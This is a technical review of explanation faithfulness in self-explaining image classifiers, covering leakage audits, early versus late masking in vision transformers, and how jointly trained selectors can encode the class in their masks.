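Suppose a model assigns 10 points to the wing. If it assigns the wing 6 points when only the wing is visible, the conflation for this region is 40%. If it still assigns the wing 7 points after the wing is painted over, the retained evidence is 70%. Ideally, both would be close to zero.

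Tomczyk and colleagues also ranked the parts of each image by the contribution the model assigned to them and by the actual effect of removing each one, then correlated the two rankings. These results are for 200 CUB test images, with the evidence measured by painting over regions in the mean colour.

| | Conflation (%) | Retained evidence (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0 | 83.7 | 0.17 |
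| ProtoPFormer | 33.9 | 83.7 | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 9.8 | 82.5 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8 | 66.0 | 0.34 |
| Model by Zhu and colleagues | 20.7 | 85.6 | 0.23 |
| SOP | 1.7 | 11.6 | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.94 |

The part- and prototype-based models kept between 62 and 108% of a part's evidence when its pixels were replaced with the mean colour, a blur or noise. The 108% was for PDiscoFormer, which assigned more evidence to blurred parts than to sharp ones.

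High retention can have causes other than leakage. ProtoViT kept 82.5% of a part's evidence when the part was removed, but the evidence changed by only 9.8% when everything else was removed. So either the part and its surroundings are each enough to produce most of the score, or much of the score is a constant that depends on neither. The second possibility is realistic for models that report similarities, because a prototype can have nonzero similarity to an unrelated patch. If an unrelated patch typically scores 0.6 and a good match 0.8, retention will be at least 75% even if the evidence is entirely local.

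This doesn't affect the rank correlations, because adding a constant to every part's score leaves the ranking unchanged. They are low for all six earlier models. Even for PDiscoFormer, the best of them, the part given the most credit is a weak indicator of which part's removal would matter most.

SOP shows that preventing leakage is not enough to make an explanation faithful. Its evidence comes almost entirely from the right pixels, but the contributions it claims for its groups of pixels are nearly unrelated to the effect of removing those groups. One possible reason is that SOP chooses its groups separately for each image, so removing one group may change which others it selects.

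### IsoPartFormer

The last row of the table is IsoPartFormer, which Tomczyk and colleagues designed to pass the audit. It first finds six parts in each object, using features from a frozen pretrained transformer and no human annotation of parts. The classifier's transformer then processes each part as a separate sequence. The model shifts the position embeddings so that every part sits in the centre of the grid, and averages each part's final tokens into one vector $f_k$.

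Processing each part in isolation would lose clues such as the relative length of a beak, so the model also computes a vector $f_{uv}$ for each of the 15 pairs of parts. The tokens of the two parts attend to each other in the last four of the model's 40 blocks, and no token receives information from a third part.

For each class $c$, the model learns one prototype per part, $P_{ck}$, and one per pair of parts, $Q_{c,uv}$. The class score is

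$$z_c = \sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big) + \sum_{(u,v)} \frac{s'}{|\mathcal{E}|}\big(\cos(f_{uv}, Q_{c,uv}) - 1\big)$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the object that part $k$ covers, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales. A cosine is at most 1, so every term is a penalty for a poor match, and the class with the smallest total penalty wins. The explanation reports how much smaller each penalty is than the average for the next three classes. If the head's term is −2 for "cliff swallow" and −5, −4 and −6 for the three runners-up, the head contributes 3 points to the decision.

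As with other additive scores, the exact sum guarantees little by itself, but IsoPartFormer also controls what each term can depend on. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of a bird with the same part from another species, that part's term favoured the new species in 57 to 80% of cases on the fine-grained datasets, and the original species in at most 0.5%. The terms of the other parts barely changed. The explanations also passed the model-randomisation test.

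The rank correlation of 0.94 is less surprising than it seems next to the others, because a model that adds up independently computed terms should respond predictably when one of them changes. The ablation is more informative because it holds the rest of the design fixed. With a frozen transformer and ordinary attention, the correlation was 0.53. Isolating the parts raised it to 0.85 and lowered accuracy only from 89.9% to 89.2%. Fine-tuning the finished design gave a correlation of 0.90 in this comparison when the parts were isolated, but 0.31 with full attention. Training with full attention apparently caused the part tokens to use information from the rest of the bird.

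The version with full attention also retained 86.0% of a part's evidence, compared with 5.9% for the version with isolation. Both versions use the same scoring rule, so a constant in the score is unlikely to explain the difference. This is the preprint's best evidence that attention causes the problem.

Isolation lowered IsoPartFormer's accuracy by between 0.7 and 3.2 percentage points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same model with full attention. The largest version fell from 92.6% to 91.9% on birds and from 94.6% to 91.5% on aircraft, where it made over 50% more mistakes. Tomczyk and colleagues also stress that IsoPartFormer beats earlier interpretable models that leak, with an average of 94.3% over 11 datasets against 93.7% for the model by Zhu and colleagues. The comparison favors IsoPartFormer, because its transformer is much larger. The ViT-B version, which is the same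 size as Zhu and colleagues' model, averaged 93.0%.

The guarantee also has a gap, because a part's term doesn't depend strictly on that part alone. IsoPartFormer finds its parts with features computed from the whole image, so the outline of the head can depend on the tail. The weight $w_k$ also depends on the size of the whole object, so a larger tail shrinks the head's term even if the head's pixels stay the same. The audit found a conflation of exactly zero, presumably because it kept the outlines and weights fixed when it removed the other parts. The swap test suggests that the effect is small, but a classifier could in principle learn to encode information in the shapes of its parts.

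The pair terms make explanations less specific. Training pushes every term to predict the class by itself, so the term for head and wing can repeat the evidence from the head. The head then counts in its own term and in five pair terms, and the explanation doesn't show how much each part contributed to a pair term.

All of these results come from the researchers who proposed the audit, trained the competing models and built the winning model. Conflation is zero by definition for the kind of model they advocate. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the collapse of the other models is too large for tuning alone to explain. I trust the comparison between IsoPartFormer and its own full-attention version more than the ranking of competitors.

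Tomczyk and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 33 people, who used explanations to choose a bird's species from four candidates and to predict the model's decision.

| | Chose the true species (%) | Predicted the model's decision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 | 51.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 | 33.3 |

They report a significant difference only from PDiscoFormer. The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, so the lead over Grad-CAM in choosing the species would be three answers. Predicting the model's decision tests faithfulness more directly than choosing the species, but people could also predict it well because the explanation helps them recognise the bird and the model is usually right.

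### Auditing IA-ViT

Tomczyk and colleagues did not audit IA-ViT, so their tables do not include its leakage. Nothing in its architecture prevents leakage, though. The patch tokens pass through 12 blocks of ordinary attention before they reach the interpreter, which mixes them again.

An audit of IA-ViT would first have to choose regions, because the model produces 196 patch weights and no parts. The tester could pass only the 20 patches with the highest weights and the class token through the extractor, then check whether the predictor still chooses the same class. Randomly chosen connected groups of 20 patches would provide the baseline. As in the original audit, the tester would then retrain the last blocks and the head on isolated regions to measure how much of any drop came from the unfamiliar input.

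The attention weights can't serve as evidence in this test because they sum to one over whatever patches are present, so an isolated region always receives all the attention. The pixel test avoids this problem by keeping all 196 patches. If the hull of a boat receives 40% of the interpreter's attention, and still receives 30% when painted over in the mean colour, the retained share is 75%. The map would then highlight the hull's location largely because of something elsewhere in the image.

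Even a good result would apply only to the interpreter, so the tester would also have to track the predictor's class probability, as in a deletion test. Isolating the region can't replace that step, because it shows only whether the region is sufficient. The predictor may recognise a boat from the hull alone and still use the water when given the whole photograph.

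## Classifying only from the selected region

Some self-explaining models use two networks. A selector processes the whole image and chooses some of its patches, and a predictor classifies the image from those patches alone. The selected region is the explanation. If it excludes the water around a boat, the predictor can't use the water to classify the image. IA-ViT's interpreter, by contrast, leaves the predictor's input unchanged.

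The guarantee that comes with classifying only from the selected region depends on where in the network the model removes the other patches and on how much the choice of patches itself reveals about the class.

### Late and early masking

Late masking lets the feature extractor process the whole image and then discards the tokens of the unselected patches. Early masking discards those patches first. If $h$ is the feature extractor, $g$ the classification head and $s$ a mask with a 1 for every selected patch and a 0 for every other, the two designs compute

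$$y_{late} = g(h(x)\odot s), \qquad y_{early} = g(h(x \odot s))$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Leakage through self-attention undermines late masking, since the hull's tokens may already contain information about the water when the mask removes the water's own tokens.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, measured the difference by training classifiers on the 200 bird species of CUB and testing them on images of the same birds with new backgrounds. A separate network, trained on annotated outlines, produced the bird masks for both designs. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network of about the same size as ViT-B, and "frozen" means that only the classification head was trained.

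| Accuracy on new backgrounds (%) | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, frozen | 76.55 | 76.55 | 86.93 |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | 68.36 | 74.76 | 88.81 |
| ConvNeXt-B, frozen | 65.96 | 77.95 | 80.10 |
| ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned | 76.20 | 78.42 | 87.01 |

Late masking did not improve the frozen vision transformer's accuracy, but it added 12 points for the frozen convolutional network, whose features stay closer to the pixels they came from. Fine-tuning the transformer without a mask lowered its accuracy on new backgrounds by eight points while slightly raising its accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it had apparently learned to rely on the backgrounds. Early masking prevented this without reducing accuracy on the original photographs, where the early-masked ViT-B reached 91.37%, compared with 89.38% without a mask.

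### Blocking the removed tokens

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, built early masking into a self-explaining model called iFAM, short for "inherently faithful attention maps". Its predictor is a vision transformer that adds a matrix $M$ to the attention scores in every layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \log(s_i s_j)$$

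With $\log 0$ taken as $-\infty$, $M_{ij}$ is 0 when patches $i$ and $j$ are both selected and $-\infty$ when either is removed. The softmax exponentiates each score, and $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, so a removed patch gets an attention weight of exactly zero. The factor $s_j$ keeps removed patch $j$ from influencing the prediction, because no other token receives anything from it. The factor $s_i$ only affects updates to removed tokens, which nothing uses, so an implementation can leave those tokens out. Patches don't exchange information before the first attention layer, so blocking a token has the same effect as deleting its pixels.

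Many earlier designs used soft masks, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. A soft mask, like an attention weight, only multiplies a value, so it lets information through even when its entries are tiny. During training, the network can learn large values that make up for small weights, though not for weights of zero.

### How iFAM selects

iFAM's first stage processes the full image, because recognising which patches belong to a bird often takes context. It uses PDiscoFormer's method to divide the patches into $K$ parts and a background. Its training needs only class labels, plus losses that shape the parts. These losses keep the vectors that represent different parts distinct from one another and, on most datasets, favour background near the edges of the image.

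iFAM rounds the soft part assignments from the first stage, merges all the parts into one binary mask, and passes the selected patches to the second stage. During joint training, rounding would prevent the selector from learning from the predictor's errors, because a small change in a soft value usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. The straight-through method avoids this by using the rounded values to compute the prediction and the soft values to compute the gradient. If the selector gives a patch a weight of 0.8, the predictor receives the whole patch, but training adjusts the 0.8 as if the predictor had used it.

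Running two transformers takes less than twice as much computation as running one. Aniraj and colleagues estimate 22.8 billion operations per image if the second stage receives 60 of the 196 patches, compared with 17.5 billion for a plain ViT-B.

The parts are the same for all classes, so a user can inspect a few images, find a part that covers something irrelevant, and remove it from every future prediction without retraining. Aniraj and colleagues tried this on MetaShift, a cat-versus-dog task in which most training images show either a cat indoors or a dog outdoors. When the model used eight parts, one covered indoor objects. Removing it raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 78.8% to 81.7%. Accuracy rose to 83.0% when they also dropped patches that fitted their part poorly.

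That is an advantage over a model with no parts to remove. But iFAM with four parts reached 88.6% on the same group without intervention, so choosing the right number of parts mattered more than intervening on a model with the wrong number. On chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where a drainage tube can reveal the diagnosis, the two interventions raised the area under the ROC curve for the hardest group from 65.9 to 69.0 but lowered the overall figure from 92.1 to 91.1.

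### Results on changed backgrounds

ImageNet-9 has test images with the object in front of a background from its own class or from a random one. iFAM classified 93.5% of the images with matching backgrounds correctly and 91.1% of those with random ones, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. The ViT-B version of DINOv2, the pretrained model iFAM starts from, scored 93.1% and 87.1%, a gap of 6.0 points. Nearly all of iFAM's improvement is therefore on random backgrounds. Aniraj and colleagues report that networks trained only on ImageNet had smaller gaps than DINOv2, so DINOv2 isn't the strongest competitor on this test. A ViT-B with separate training against background bias had a gap of 4.2 points.

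If the predictor received only the object, its accuracy should hardly depend on the background. The remaining 2.4 points presumably come from the selection, which may include background patches, patches that straddle the object's outline, or different parts of the object when the background changes.

The task in Waterbirds is to separate waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show the bird on the matching background. Aniraj and colleagues report accuracy on the hardest group, such as waterbirds on land. iFAM reached 97.0%, compared with 97.2% for early masking with ground-truth outlines and 84.0% for late masking with the same outlines.

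That 13-point difference probably overstates the effect of leakage. DINOv2, fine-tuned without a mask, beat every earlier method for reducing background bias, the best of which reached 90.6%. A model without a mask has at least as much access to the background as a late-masked one, so something else in the training must have lowered the late-masked model's score. On the 200-species version of the test, which gives a more believable comparison, iFAM reached about 86%, PDiscoFormer with late masking about 76%, and early masking with the separate outline network 88.8%.

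### What the mask guarantees

iFAM's prediction has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(x_S, S), \qquad S = q(x)$$

where $q$ is the selector, $S$ the set of selected patches and $x_S$ their pixels. If someone repaints the water and $S$ stays the same, the prediction can't change. This holds for every image and every way of repainting, which is more than any deletion test can establish. The mask therefore shows exactly which pixels the second stage used.

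The mask doesn't show why the selector chose those pixels. Since $S$ depends on the whole image, the water around a boat can still affect the classification by changing the selection. A selector trained on boats at sea might use the waterline to find the hull, then miss half of the hull when the boat is on a trailer. The mask also doesn't show which of the selected pixels mattered. If it covers 60 patches, the decision may have depended on only two of them, and ordinary attention mixes information from all 60.

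The selected region doesn't always match the object. On the 200-species test, its overlap with the bird's true outline averaged between 64 and 70% (100% is a perfect match). The model often assigned objects in the new backgrounds to one of the bird's parts.

### Encoding the class in the selection

The formula above has a second input, $S$ itself, and this leads to the main objection to the whole approach. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied selectors and predictors that learn together by maximising

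$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x_S, S) - \lambda\,R(S)\big]$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second penalises large selections. Suppose the selector identifies from the full image whether it shows a cat or a dog, then selects patch 1 for every cat and patch 2 for every dog. The predictor soon learns to classify every image correctly from the patch's position, even if the patch shows only a piece of ceiling.

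This solution gives a lower training loss. A selector that shows the whole animal might need 30 patches for the same accuracy. If the penalty is 0.01 per patch, those patches add 0.30 to the loss, while a code that uses one patch adds 0.01. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image determines the class and there are no more classes than features, the best solution never selects more than one feature. In the proof, the selector classifies the image and encodes the class in the mask as a pattern of ones and zeros, with as few ones as possible. With 196 patches there are 196 ways to select one and 19,110 ways to select two, more than enough for the thousand classes of ImageNet. When the class is uncertain, different patterns can stand for different probabilities.

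This happened with L2X, a jointly trained model that classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel. A related failure is that an explanation can omit features that determine which other features matter. In a patient with chest pain, for example, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the blood test to choose the scan, then show only the scan, leaving the blood test out of the explanation.

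### A predictor trained on random masks

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor separately, on random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half, whatever the image shows. These masks contain no information about the class, so the predictor has to learn from the pixel values. The selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor, which never adapts to the selector's masks. They call the method REAL-X. A network trained the same way can also test other selectors, and they call this network EVAL-X.

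| Accuracy on handwritten digits (%) | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's single pixels are almost worthless without the code, since guessing would give about 10%. BASE-X is the most useful comparison because it shares REAL-X's optimisation method but trains both networks jointly. The 30-point difference between them is good evidence that joint training causes the problem. However, EVAL-X has its own weakness, because the random masks used in its training almost always leave around 392 of the 784 pixels visible, so a selection of one or twenty pixels is unlike anything it was trained on.

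A bad EVAL-X score is therefore a warning, but a good score doesn't rule out encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selected words from film reviews to encode the label a model had already predicted. With only ten words per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7%, high enough to pass the test. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove that neither EVAL-X nor ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, reliably ranks explanations without encoding above those with it. They propose a replacement score, STRIPE-X, which does.

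### Selections that depend on hidden features

Random masks stop the predictor from learning an arbitrary code, but a selector that has processed the whole input can still choose what to leave out. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a hospital note containing the phrase "denies chest pain". Without using any code, an explanation that omits "denies" may make a patient with a 55% chance of readmission appear to have an 80% chance, even though every word it shows is in the note.

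Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derive the exact condition under which a selection reveals only the values it shows. The probability of selecting a set of features may depend only on the values of the features in that set. If changing a hidden feature can change the selection, the selection contains information about that feature.

They tested this on an artificial task with ten binary features, where they could compute the highest accuracy possible for any selector meeting the condition. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded it, which is possible only if their selections revealed something about the hidden features. REAL-X therefore reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

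Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, reveals features step by step. Each choice depends only on the features already revealed and can't be undone. This satisfies the condition, but the first choice has to be the same for every image, because no features have been revealed yet. SUWR classified small pictures of clothing well from a few patches of nine pixels each. On ordinary photographs, where the object can be anywhere, starting without information about the image would probably waste many patches on background.

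### Replacing instead of removing

Hide&Seek, a model by Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, returns to joint training but conceals the mask from the predictor. Instead of leaving a gap, it fills in the unselected features with values drawn at random from the data:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the real feature, $\hat{x}_j$ is the random replacement, and $m_j$ is a mask value between 0 and 1. The predictor receives only $z$, which looks like an ordinary input. In the scheme for cats and dogs, the predictor could no longer easily detect whether the real patch was patch 1 or patch 2.

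Ellinson and colleagues tested whether the selector picks a feature that determines which other features matter. Hide&Seek picked it in a median of 100% of cases, L2X in about 58% and INVASE in about 51%. REAL-X also reached 100%, but it took 76 seconds to train, compared with 5 seconds for Hide&Seek.

They state that leakage is impossible in the ideal version, where the mask values are exactly 0 or 1 and the replacements fit the selected features. This assumes that the filled-in inputs are distributed like real ones, which may not hold when the selection depends on hidden values. For example, suppose the task is to predict whether two fair coins match. One coin alone gives no information about this. But suppose the selector sees both coins, keeps a tail whenever there is one, and replaces the other coin with a new toss. The predictor can then receive two heads only if both coins were originally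 heads, so it canCorrectly classify that input as a match every time. If it makes the best guess for all other inputs, its overall accuracy is 62.5% instead of 50%.

The practical version departs further from the ideal because it uses mask values between 0 and 1 and draws each feature's replacement separately. In a photograph, independently drawn patches would not fit their surroundings, so a predictor could learn to recognise them and recover the mask. Ellinson and colleagues tested the model on tabular data and on images of handwritten 3s and 8s, where the relationships between neighbouring pixels are far simpler than in photographs.

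### Could iFAM encode the class?

iFAM trains its selector and predictor jointly, and its predictor receives the exact mask, because the position embeddings reveal where the selected patches came from. It also breaks Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition by design, since its selector uses the whole image. So would any good method for outlining objects. The outline of a bird reveals that the patches just outside it aren't bird, and a long-necked outline is evidence for a heron. Breaking the condition is therefore not enough to make an explanation misleading, but it leaves room for a code.

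The part losses make a crude code difficult because they require parts to represent similar things in every class. A selector that showed one corner for cats and another for dogs would incur a high loss. The objective also doesn't directly reward small selections, and iFAM drops parts at random during training, which would corrupt a code that relied on them. But the selector could still use a subtler code, such as adding one patch to the left of the animal for cats and one to the right for dogs, which would barely change the shape of any part. The straight-through gradient would reinforce that choice if it helped the predictor.

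Aniraj and colleagues support the part losses with an ablation. Without them, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 80.2% on the 200-species test and from 88.6% to 79.1% on the hardest MetaShift group. But the ablated model also had one part instead of four. The test also measures reliance on backgrounds, not encoding. A selector that recognised the species from the bird itself and encoded it in its selection would do well on any background.

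Another row of the same ablation is better evidence. The first stage alone, classifying with late masking, reached 76.0% on the 200-species test, while the full model reached 86.1%. If the second stage only decoded the first stage's decision, the two scores should be about equal. The second stage must therefore get a good deal of information from the pixels, unless joint training made the first stage much more robust.

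An easy, direct test would be to paint all the selected patches grey, keep the mask, and measure how often the predictor is still correct. Some success is legitimate because outlines are informative, so the result needs a baseline, such as a predictor trained in the same way on masks from a network that never learned the classes. If iFAM's masks revealed the class much more often than the baseline masks did, its selector would be encoding the class in the mask.

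Using such a network as the selector from the start would prevent the selector and predictor from learning a code together. Aniraj and colleagues compare iFAM with this option, using masks from FOUND, a method that locates objects without labels. Early masking with FOUND reached 95.2% on the hardest Waterbirds group, 1.8 points below iFAM.
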